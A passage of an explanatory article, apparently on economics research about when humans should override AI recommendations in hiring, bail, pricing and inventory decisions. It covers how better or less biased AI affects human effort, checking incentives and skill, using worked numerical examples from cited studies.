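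The result concerns some cases rather than the average, so a rule that loses 0.2 on one applicant and gains 0.5 on the next may still be worth having. To judge whether it is, the owner would need to know the manager's cut-off and the quality of his information. The model assumes that both are common knowledge, but Xu acknowledges that the two are hard to estimate separately using people's actual decisions.

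### What hiring managers' overrides reveal

Hoffman and colleagues found a way to learn something about both. In their model, a manager values an applicant at (1 − k)a + kb, where a is the applicant's worth to the firm and b is anything else that sways the manager. The weight k is zero for a manager who cares only about the firm's interest and one for a manager who ignores it. The term b can reflect a preference, such as the manager's liking for people from his old school, or a mistake, such as overconfidence in his ability to read people.

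Managers in this model override more often when k is higher or their private information is better, so the number of overrides doesn't show which of these is the cause. The quality of their workers can help distinguish them. If managers overrode only because they knew more, those who overrode most would end up with the best workers.

Hoffman and colleagues used data from 15 firms that filled similar low-skilled service jobs and had introduced an online test. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score, but managers could hire whomever they wanted. The researchers judged the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed, because the firms spent weeks on paid training and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

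Introducing the test lengthened hires' average stay by about 25 percent, so the scores contained useful information. Managers still often hired someone with a lower score while a higher-scoring applicant was available. The managers who made such exceptions more often hired people who left sooner. Their hires' stays were 6 to 7 percent shorter for each standard deviation, or roughly ten percentage points, by which a manager's exception rate exceeded the average.

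A more direct comparison supports the same conclusion. Some high-scoring applicants whom a manager had passed over were hired at the same place in a later month. Those with green scores stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, but only 4 percent longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a gap that could be due to chance. The managers also do not seem to have traded length of stay for productivity. Figures on output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign that people hired as exceptions worked faster.

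This was not an experiment, and the data did not include job offers, so some apparent overrides may have been cases where the green applicants had turned the job down. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at months with enough green applicants to fill every post, which makes that explanation less likely. A bigger limitation is that the managers were recruiters who generally did not supervise the people they hired, and the jobs involved one simple task and no teamwork. When someone is choosing a close colleague for a complicated job, there is more to know that a test would miss, and they have more reason to choose well.

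### The few judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or commit a new offence, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode its recommendation in 18 percent of cases, releasing more than half of the defendants it recommended detaining and detaining 12 percent of those it recommended releasing.

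A judge may disagree with the algorithm because the judge wants to release more people or has a different view of who is dangerous. To isolate the judges' skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared that group with the 80 percent whom the algorithm rated safest. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from the records of more lenient judges. They could do this because the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random.

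On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of judges did worse than it and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups were also similar in age, politics and experience, though far fewer of the successful judges had worked in law enforcement. The successful judges differed in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources. The less successful judges put too much weight on details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants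 after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Most of these failures look more like mistakes than the pursuit of private aims. The law gave the judges a single objective, and the results were similar whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new offences or only violent ones. A mistaken judge harms the public as much as a biased one, but the remedy may differ, since a judge who wants to predict well has a reason to learn from feedback.

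The setting also gave the judges little chance to do well. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. A judge who had talked to the defendant at length might have had more to add. On the other hand, the algorithm that outperformed them was only a simple points system, though it predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

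### Overrides by buyers and pricing managers

Retailers can test overrides more cleanly because they can ignore some at random and compare the results. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a twelve-month experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts seller with more than 30,000 products. Some stores followed the buyers' overrides, while others, chosen at random, kept to the algorithm's choices. The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77 percent less profitable. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent for products new to the market, but most car parts are not new, so overrides lowered profitability overall.

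*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets the prices, and managers who specialise in a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it with a bigger discount. The managers know about trends that are not yet in the data, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm adapts prices to each market.

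For the first experiment, the company predicted how each override would affect its profit margin, then blocked a random selection from the worse half for 15 days. This cut revenue from the affected products by 60 percent but raised profit by 237 percent. In the second experiment, which covered about 650,000 products, the company blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality, and profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though that gain was not statistically significant. The predictions could partly distinguish the managers' useful overrides from their harmful ones in advance.

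People seem to help most when the AI has little data to learn from. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that managers' overrides improved forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but made forecasts worse when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

A person with extra information may not use it well after seeing an AI's prediction. In an experiment in *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists judged chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Without the AI, the history improved their judgements most in the cases where it was most valuable. When they saw the AI's prediction, the pattern reversed. A hospital that keeps radiologists in charge because they know the patient's history may therefore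 get less from that knowledge than it expects.

### Giving the right to some people and not others

If a tenth of judges beat the algorithm, it makes sense to let only those judges override it, but they are hard to identify. The cut-offs for α in the previous section require the same kind of selection. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' data handled about 610 cases each on average, which works out at roughly 110 overrides, yet the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify reliably who was good. A manager who fills ten posts a year would produce even less evidence over a whole career.

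Counting overrides is easier, but its value depends on the setting. Managers who frequently overrode the hiring test did worse than those who seldom did, so a firm like those studied could reasonably restrict the managers who override most. Among the judges, the same rule would have restricted good judges as well as bad ones.

Granting override rights by group takes less data than granting them person by person. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 553 workers who restock vending machines in China. Experienced workers benefited most from a limited right to override. In a simulation, a policy that tailored override rights increased the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 percent, but the researchers did not test it in the field.

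### Limiting the number of overrides

The vending experiment mainly tested a cap on how many of an AI's decisions workers could change. The AI decided how much of each product to put in each machine. Some workers could not change its decisions, some could change them freely, and some could only reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine.

| Right to override | Effect on stock | Effect on sales |
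|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| Two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm |

The effects are relative to workers who could not override. Limiting workers to two overrides kept about two thirds of the reduction in stock and avoided the loss of sales, because they made better choices about which products to override.

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a person should use a fixed number of overrides. The person should use one only if the gain now exceeds the value of keeping it for later. Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two cases to go. An override would help in half of all cases, with an average gain of 10 when it does. Keeping the override for the last case is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the caseworker should use it on the current case only if the gain is more than 5. When most gains are modest and a few are enormous,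 the caseworker should save overrides for the rare emergency, but there is little point in waiting if all gains are similar.

Multiplying all the gains by ten changes none of this, because the value of waiting rises tenfold too. How often people should override therefore depends on how unequal the gains are, not on their average size.

Pokharel and colleagues assume that the caseworker wants to do the most good. Without that assumption, a cap is less attractive, because people will keep the overrides they care about most. A manager who may overrule the AI only once a year can still use that override to hire his nephew. Caps should therefore work well against careless or habitual overrides but badly against favouritism. Zalando's approach of screening each proposed override could prevent that hire, but it might also block a manager who has noticed something that the prediction cannot take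 into account.

Any limit may also make people work less, as Athey and colleagues' model implies. The Zalando experiments could not detect this, because the managers did not know that the company was blocking some of their prices, so they had no reason to stop looking for good ones. The vending experiment is more reassuring, since its workers did their jobs under the different rules. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that restrictions could demoralise managers, including those with valuable knowledge.

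### Requiring reasons

A firm could instead let people override the AI as often as they like, provided they explain why. This should be easier for someone with relevant knowledge than for someone trying to favor a relative. The evidence on whether it works is indirect, and it suggests that people who expect scrutiny do what they think will look best to the reviewer.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 220 people classified blurred images. After each answer, they saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85 percent of the time and could switch to it. Everyone joined a short video call at the end to hear whether they had won a bonus. Half knew beforehand that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The review did not affect their pay, but they used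 the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less than the other half, apparently to avoid looking dependent on it, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

Elected judges reacted in the opposite direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, so scrutiny altered how often these judges overrode the algorithm without noticeably improving their decisions.

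A rule requiring people to give reasons only when they override the AI would probably resemble the election more than the video call, because they could follow the AI without defending their decision. It would discourage a cautious person's useful overrides as well as the harmful ones. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the AI, would avoid favouring either choice. But neither study tested such a rule, and people can invent written reasons after deciding.

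Showing people the results of their decisions may influence them more than asking them to explain those decisions. According to IESE Business School, pricing managers at the fashion retailer Zara tended to depart from their software's recommendations when they had too many to check. Zara then gave them clearer feedback on the revenue from their prices, and those who had overridden the software most began to follow it more. This feedback can correct a manager's mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't change private aims, and it works only if it measures the right thing. For example, if a grocer reported only empty shelves to its store managers, they would learn to order even more.

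## Whether a better AI helps when the person keeps the final say

Suppose the owner lets the manager keep the final say, and the software supplier offers an upgrade that finds the best applicant more often. Although the manager can still ignore the advice, he will probably read fewer applications once he knows the software is better. Even if the price is low, the owner needs to know whether the better advice makes up for the manager's reduced effort.

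### What a small improvement does

Under human authority, the AI's advice matters only when the manager finds nothing himself. In the worked example (α = 0.9, β = 0.5, b = 0.6 and E = 0.5), his effort is 0.45, so he relies on the AI in 55 percent of cases. If the AI's reliability rises by one percentage point, the owner gains 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.0055 from better advice in those cases.

The manager now has a better fallback, so he also reduces his effort by 0.003, which is βb times the rise in reliability. Each success he gives up would have been worth 0.9 to the owner, while the AI's advice that replaces it is worth 0.5 on average. The owner therefore loses 0.003 × 0.4 = 0.0012 from the lower effort, leaving a net gain of 0.0043.

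For any values, the owner's gain per unit of reliability is

(1 − e) − βb(α − E)

The first part is the better advice and the second is the lost effort. Putting in the manager's effort, (1 − βE)b, along with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, gives

1 − 1.45b + bE

With this cost of effort, the manager's best payoff b is also the probability that he would learn the facts without the AI. At b = 0.6, the owner's gain from improving the AI is 0.13 + 0.6E, where E is the AI's reliability, so every improvement benefits the owner. At b = 1, the gain is E − 0.45, so improvements hurt the owner until reliability reaches 0.45. The table gives the owner's expected payoff.

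| | E = 0 | E = 0.2 | E = 0.45 | E = 0.7 | E = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| b = 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| b = 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The rows differ because of how much the manager would achieve alone. A manager with b = 1 would always learn the facts without an AI, so whenever he relies on it, advice of uncertain value replaces research worth 0.9. A manager with b = 0.6 would find nothing 40 percent of the time, so even a mediocre AI is useful. A weak AI therefore does the most damage in firms whose people already do the job well. With these values of α and β, every improvement in the AI helps as long as b is below about 0.69.

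The payoffs all meet at E = 0.9 because the AI's advice is then worth as much on average as an informed manager's choice, so his effort no longer affects the owner. The owner would already do slightly better by letting the AI decide, since the cut-off in this example is 0.875. Even an owner who switches at that cut-off needs a reliability of about 0.89 to regain the payoff of 0.90 that the manager with b = 1 would produce with no AI.

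Athey and colleagues point out that the problem remains even with perfect alignment. If α and b are both 1 and β is 0.5, the owner's payoff falls from 1 to 0.875 as reliability rises from zero to one half. Once the manager has done the research, he wants what the owner wants, but he bears the cost of the research himself and so does less of it.

A firm that upgrades its AI in small steps may give up on AI too soon. With a b = 1 manager, each early step lowers the owner's payoff, although a large enough jump in reliability would have raised it. The firm can't rely on the manager's opinion of the upgrade either, because a better fallback always makes him better off. Between E = 0 and E = 0.45, his expected payoff, after the cost of effort, rises from 0.50 to about 0.53, while the owner's falls from 0.90 to 0.80.

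Effort declines smoothly in this example, but in practice it may drop suddenly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how closely to check the result. A small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can switch the worker from checking the AI's output to accepting it unchecked. A firm might then upgrade its AI several times without seeing any change in its staff's behaviour, only for checking to collapse after the next upgrade.

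### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether a better AI can make people's decisions worse. A simple model predicts that it can. In the model, a person can make an effort to find the right answer with certainty. If they value a correct decision ten times as much as avoiding that effort, they check only when the AI's answer has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. They make no mistakes with a useless AI, because they check everything, or with a perfect one, because its answers are always right. With an AI in between, they accept some answers that are probably right without checking them, and some of those are wrong.

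Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and chose whom to interview for a post that needed mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so every decision had a known right answer. One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or 100 percent of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each one. The results below cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

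| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Decided correctly | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent over ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not open noticeably more sections of the applications, so they seem to have spent longer thinking about much the same information.

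The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The gap of one percentage point between recruiters using the two imperfect AIs could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also scored each decision from 1 to 10 according to whether it was right and how confident the recruiter was. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on that scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The claim that the better AI led to worse decisions depends on this second measure.

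The weaker AI raised experienced recruiters' accuracy by about 3 percentage points and that of less experienced recruiters by almost nothing. Less experienced recruiters gained more from the perfect AI, which improved their accuracy by 17 points, compared with 11 for experienced recruiters. Recruiters with the weaker AI were about 3 points more accurate than those without an AI in both halves of the scored applications, so if they learned to work with it better over time, as Dell'Acqua reports, they must have done so during the practice round.

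The experiment therefore supports the prediction that people make less effort when the AI is better, but gives only weak evidence that this makes their decisions worse. Reduced effort also mattered little in a fact-checking experiment described later, in the section on dividing decisions between the person and the AI.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same figures. The better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time on its own, but the recruiters who used it were right about 74 percent of the time. The recruiters with the weaker AI did no better than it would have done alone. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

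For this task, Collins is right. In the model, too, the decision goes to the AI once its choice is at least as good as an informed person's, and these recruiters were right only 72 percent of the time on their own. But the experiment removed most of the reasons for having a recruiter. The recruiters had to ignore everything except mathematical ability, and they couldn't interview anyone or phone a former employer. Dell'Acqua also knew the right answers and so could measure the AI's accuracy, which a firm filling a real post usually can't do until long after the hire.

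The recruiters also made a mistake that isn't in the model. In the model, a manager who has learned nothing follows the AI. The recruiters with the perfect AI knew it was right more than 99 percent of the time, yet they followed it only about 85 percent of the time, which lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points. People can therefore work too little and also override the AI too often in the same job. Giving them a worse AI might make them work harder, but it wouldn't stop them from overriding it too often.

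Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time. The instructions described the 85 percent AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75 percent AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". The recruiters may have reacted more to those words than to the numbers. If so, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly.

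### When people misjudge how good the AI is

How hard people work depends on how good they think the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show that when people overestimate an AI, a larger and more capable model can worsen their joint performance with it.

In one model, a worker has a fixed number of hours for projects. The worker sets up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then reviews the result and corrects any errors they find. More time on review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If the AI improves and the worker judges correctly how good it is, the worker reviews less and takes on more projects, and total output rises.

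Suppose a worker has 40 hours, setting up a project takes one hour, and each hour of review corrects 63 percent of the remaining errors. Suppose also, as Qi and Wang assume, that the worker overestimates the AI, and does so more the larger the model is.

| AI alone succeeds | Worker believes it succeeds | Successes with this belief | Successes with a correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 12.7 | 12.7 |
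| 10% | 28% | 12.8 | 13.4 |
| 20% | 50% | 8.0 | 14.2 |
| 30% | 67% | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| 50% | 88% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

A worker who believes that the AI succeeds half the time stops reviewing, because an hour spent starting another project then seems to produce as much as an hour of review. If the AI succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the worker rushes through 40 projects and 32 fail. Raising the AI's success rate from 10 to 20 percent cuts output by more than a third, to well below what the worker would produce without AI. At 50 percent, the false belief does no harm, because even a worker who knew the truth would stop reviewing.

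Qi and Wang prove that this happens whenever the overestimate is large enough, with a threshold that depends on the set-up time. The overestimate in the table is large, about threefold in their measure of capability. A worker who underestimates the AI reviews too much and finishes too few projects. That worker's output never falls when the AI improves, but the gains come more slowly.

The firm pays each time a worker uses the AI, and the worker doesn't, so the firm wants fewer projects and more careful review than the worker chooses. This gap widens when the worker overestimates the AI and can narrow when the worker underestimates it. Correcting a sceptical worker's beliefs may therefore lower the firm's profits.

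Distrust is also useful in Dell'Acqua's model, because it makes people check more. But the model assumes that anyone who checks always gets the right answer. When people can make mistakes in checking, distrust can make their decisions worse, as it did for the recruiters who second-guessed a perfect AI.

Qi and Wang give several reasons why people may not learn an AI's true ability by using it. The same AI can be good at one task and poor at a similar one, and new versions may arrive before anyone has worked out how good the old one was. People also often find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. For instance, a manager who rejects the applicant the AI recommends will never learn how that person would have done in the job.

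*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) investigates another possible reason, that people judge an AI by what humans find difficult. Someone who does this and sees an AI solve a hard mathematical problem will expect it to read a CV correctly, since reading a CV is easier for a person. That expectation can be wrong, because tasks that are easier for people are not always easier for an AI.

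Employers can make matters worse by judging employees on how much they use AI, which rewards them for acting as if it were better than it is. Qi and Wang cite reports of firms doing this. They suggest correcting workers' beliefs about the AI. They also suggest charging workers for some or all of the cost of running it, so that they start fewer projects and review each one more carefully. The firm can pass on the full cost when the AI is cheap, but it has to pay a larger share as the AI becomes more expensive, or workers will stop using it.

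### Paying people to keep checking

A firm that can't rely on people's own interest in the outcome might pay them to check the AI, but it then faces Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox. In the earlier example, the bonus for each correct result had to rise from 5 to 50 when the AI's error rate fell from 10% to 1%.

The cost of each caught error grows even faster, rising about a hundredfold when errors become ten times rarer. At an error rate of one in ten, the firm pays about 4.75 per task, because nearly all results are correct and earn the bonus. Its checkers catch one error in every 20 tasks, so each caught error costs about 95. At an error rate of one in a hundred, the firm pays almost 50 per task and its checkers catch one error in every 200 tasks, so each caught error costs about 10,000.

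The result depends on the assumption that payments cannot be negative. A checker who had to pay the firm 50 for every error they missed would work as hard as one who received 50 for every correct result. The expected penalty would be only 0.25 per task when the AI errs one time in a hundred. But few employees would accept a job where one missed error could cost them that much, and many could not pay. Professional liability is a little like such a penalty, which may be one reason doctors check more carefully than people who label images.

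More elaborate bonus schemes might slow the growth in pay. For workers who don't mind risk, the minimum pay that Yin and colleagues derive grows with the logarithm of one divided by the error rate. It rises by the same amount each time errors become ten times rarer, while a simple bonus would have to rise tenfold.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon expect some firms to delay adopting better AI or to choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They expect others to rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures. Any of these choices can be rational for the firm, even when a person and an AI working together would produce the best results.

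The planted errors that Yin and colleagues recommend are far cheaper. At the earlier example's cost of 0.25 per task, and with an AI that errs one time in a hundred, the firm pays a little over 50 for each real error caught instead of 10,000. The firm can create planted errors by altering the AI's output, which is easy to do in large numbers but may look artificial. It can also reuse real mistakes that people corrected in the past. These look exactly like the AI's usual failures, but a firm with a very good AI won't have many of them.

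Yin and colleagues tested their method on estimating averages and other statistics from data that people label with an AI's help. The method, combined with a rule for choosing which items to send to people, reached the same precision for about 80 percent less money on an opinion survey and 70 percent less on protein data. The tests were simulations that assumed how workers respond to pay, so they do not show that real workers would respond as assumed.

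A firm can also limit payment for independent work to cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) point out that people may accept bad advice even when they know exactly how good it is. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and a person would pay 1 penny to avoid the effort of working out the answer, they do better by accepting the answer of an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are.

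In their experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had worked the answer out themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had worked the answer out themselves and the AI had low confidence on that image.

| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images completed |
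|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image made people slightly less accurate. Many just collected it, and in 45 percent of cases people chose to solve the task themselves but then entered the answer the AI had already given. The targeted bonus worked better. It raised accuracy from 50 to 57 percent on images where people tend to outperform the AI.

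However, the people with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images gives roughly 15 correct answers each, compared with 16 for those paid only for correct answers. The targeted bonus is therefore useful where mistakes are serious, as in medicine, but not where the firm mainly wants volume. It also depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. Bastani and Cachon similarly recommend choosing an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know when to pay attention.

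Pay can also fail to motivate careful work for a reason unrelated to the AI's error rate. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) argue in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Workers are then more tempted to settle for passable work, and employers must pay more to overcome that temptation.

Suppose careful work always succeeds and careless work succeeds four times out of five. Being careful costs the worker 3 and being careless costs 2. The firm sees only whether the work succeeds, so it must pay at least 5 for each success to make care worthwhile. At 5, the worker gets 5 − 3 = 2 from being careful and 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 from being careless. Now suppose AI reduces the cost of being careful to 2.5 and the cost of being careless to 1. The firm must then pay at least 7.5 for each success to keep the worker careful, even though the work has become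 easier.

The firm may prefer to give up on careful work. If the worker could get 1.8 elsewhere, the firm can pay a flat 2.8 for careless work, which leaves it with 0.8 × 12 − 2.8 = 6.8. That is more than the 4.5 it would make by paying for care, but less than the 7 it made before the AI. The worker is also worse off, because their gain from the job falls from 2 to 1.8. The firm can't always prevent these losses by refusing to buy the AI, because workers may start using it on their own. In a job overseeing an AI, careless work means approving whatever it recommends.

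### When lost effort becomes lost skill

So far we have assumed that a manager who stops reading applications can start again whenever the owner gives him a reason to. But people who stop practising something usually get worse at it. This makes the fall in effort harder to reverse, and the firm may not notice while the AI is working well.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for bowel growths that could turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find such growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and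 22.4 percent of 648 after.

A fall of about a fifth in three months is alarming if the AI caused it, but the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal pattern could explain some of the difference. The review found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill by using AI. Trials planned in advance can rule out more of the other explanations. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) use this approach with doctors of different levels of experience in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

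In the hiring firm example, raising the AI's reliability from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the owner's payoff from 0.68 to about 0.73. If the manager's chance of learning the facts then fell by a fifth because he was out of practice, the payoff would drop to 0.70, erasing more than half of the gain. The firm would also do worse if the AI became unavailable, because the manager working alone would produce a payoff of 0.43, compared with 0.54 before his skill declined.

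Better AI may make skill harder to maintain. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who learns by dealing with the AI's failures and forgets when not properly involved. The share of cases that the worker must handle personally to stay at the same level is

forgetting rate / (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)

If a worker learns ten times as fast as they forget, they need to handle half of all cases when the AI fails one time in ten. When the AI fails one time in a hundred, the worker needs to handle 91 percent, which leaves the firm little reason to use the AI.

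These figures assume that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. *The Institutional Window* also considers the case where they do learn something, and finds that a better AI still increases the required share unless people learn as much from correct answers as from failures. But the increase can be much smaller. If checking a correct answer teaches a fifth as much as dealing with a failure, the share rises only from 26 to 32 percent. A radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer probably learns a good deal from normal scans, while one who only confirms the AI's answer may learn almost nothing. How people work with the AI could therefore affect their skill more than how often it fails.

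*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People have to step in during rare and unfamiliar events, which are the ones automation leaves them least practised at handling. The paper recommends that designers plan for the limits of human attention from the start, and that organisations measure how well people oversee the AI instead of assuming they do it well.

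Whether AI raises output can also depend on people's skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people with different levels of skill who choose how hard to work with an AI's help. In this model, AI assistance can reduce productivity if people's skill depends on how they work or if the AI is unreliable.

Planted errors could help here as well as with effort, because they give the manager mistakes to learn from when the AI makes few of its own. A firm could also have the manager decide some cases without seeing the AI's recommendation, which would give him practice and show whether his judgement is getting worse. Both measures take time, and some applicants in the practice cases would get a less accurate decision than the AI could have made. An owner who expects to hand the decision to the AI within a year or two has little reason to accept these drawbacks.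 One who will need the manager's judgement for longer should count the drawbacks of practice among those of using the AI.

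## What reducing the AI's bias does when a person decides

A software supplier may offer the firm a less biased AI instead of a more reliable one. "Less biased" could mean that the AI more often recommends the best applicant for the firm, or that its mistakes no longer fall mainly on one social group.

Below, *AI bias* means recommending something other than the principal's best option, and *group bias* means treating social groups unequally. Reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other. Suppose two AIs each recommend the wrong person in ten searches out of a hundred. The first makes its mistakes at random, while the second passes over a better-qualified woman for a man all ten times. If the mistakes cost the firm the same, the owner in the model has no reason to prefer either AI, but women applying for jobs are worse off with the second.

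### Adding bias to the model

In the basic model, whenever the AI finds an option, it is the owner's favourite. Athey and colleagues also consider an AI that finds the owner's favourite only with probability μ (mu). Otherwise it recommends an option worth a share ᾱ (alpha-bar) of the owner's best payoff and a share β̄ (beta-bar) of the manager's. They assume ᾱ is at most α and β̄ is at most β, so the biased recommendation disappoints both sides.

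On average, a recommendation is then worth A = μ + (1 − μ)ᾱ to the owner and M = μβ + (1 − μ)β̄ to the manager. With B = 1 and the same simple cost of effort as before, human authority gives

Manager's effort: e = b(1 − EM)

Owner's payoff: eα + (1 − e)EA

Under AI authority, the manager's research matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the quality of the AI's recommendations doesn't affect his effort, and bias only hurts the owner. Under human authority, the manager gets the AI's choice whenever his research fails, so he works harder if he expects to dislike that choice.

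Removing a little bias therefore does two things when the manager decides. The owner gets better advice in the 1 − e of cases where the manager relies on the AI, which is worth (1 − e)E(1 − ᾱ) per unit of μ. The manager's effort also falls by bE(β − β̄), and once the AI is nearly unbiased, each success he gives up costs the owner α − E. Dividing both effects by E shows that removing the last of the bias hurts the owner if

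b(β − β̄)(α − E) > (1 − e)(1 − ᾱ)

A footnote in the working paper gives a different condition, which uses the manager's effort under AI authority and multiplies the right-hand side by α. The condition above follows from the paper's own payoffs. In both versions, bias is most useful to the owner when it annoys the manager a lot and costs the firm little.

The table compares two firms that remove all the bias from an AI whose recommendations were biased half the time. In both, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and E = 0.5.

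| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's best payoff, b | 0.6 | 1 |
| Biased option's worth to the owner, ᾱ | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Biased option's worth to the manager, β̄ | 0.2 | 0 |
| Manager's effort, before and after | 0.495, then 0.45 | 0.875, then 0.75 |
| Owner's payoff, before and after | 0.65, then 0.68 | 0.85, then 0.80 |

In the first firm, the owner gains 0.05 from better advice and loses 0.02 from reduced effort. In the second, the bias does little harm because the manager seldom needs the AI and its biased choices are nearly as good for the firm as an informed manager's. Removing the bias there gains the owner less than 0.005 from better advice, while reduced effort loses the owner 0.05.

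The second firm would do even better without an AI, because its manager would then always learn the facts and the owner would get 0.90. The same weakness made reliability improvements harmful for a manager with b = 1, so the example illustrates the effect of giving a poor AI to an excellent manager more than the merits of bias.

The case for it is stronger when the manager sometimes fails. For example, suppose b = 0.8 and the AI always recommends the second firm's biased option when it finds anything.

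| Arrangement | Manager's effort | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI authority, unbiased AI | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| No AI | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Human authority, unbiased AI | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Human authority, always biased AI | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The manager gets nothing from the biased AI's choice, so he works as hard as if he had no AI. But when he fails, the firm still has a fairly good applicant half the time.

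Bias can also change who should decide. Consider a manager with an alignment of 0.65. With the unbiased AI, the owner gets 0.60 if the AI decides and 0.57 if the manager does, so the AI should have the final say. With the first firm's biased AI, the owner gets 0.50 if the AI decides and 0.52 if the manager does, so the manager should have it. An owner who gives a mediocre manager the final say because the AI is biased should therefore reconsider once the supplier fixes the bias.

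### The case for and against an antagonistic AI

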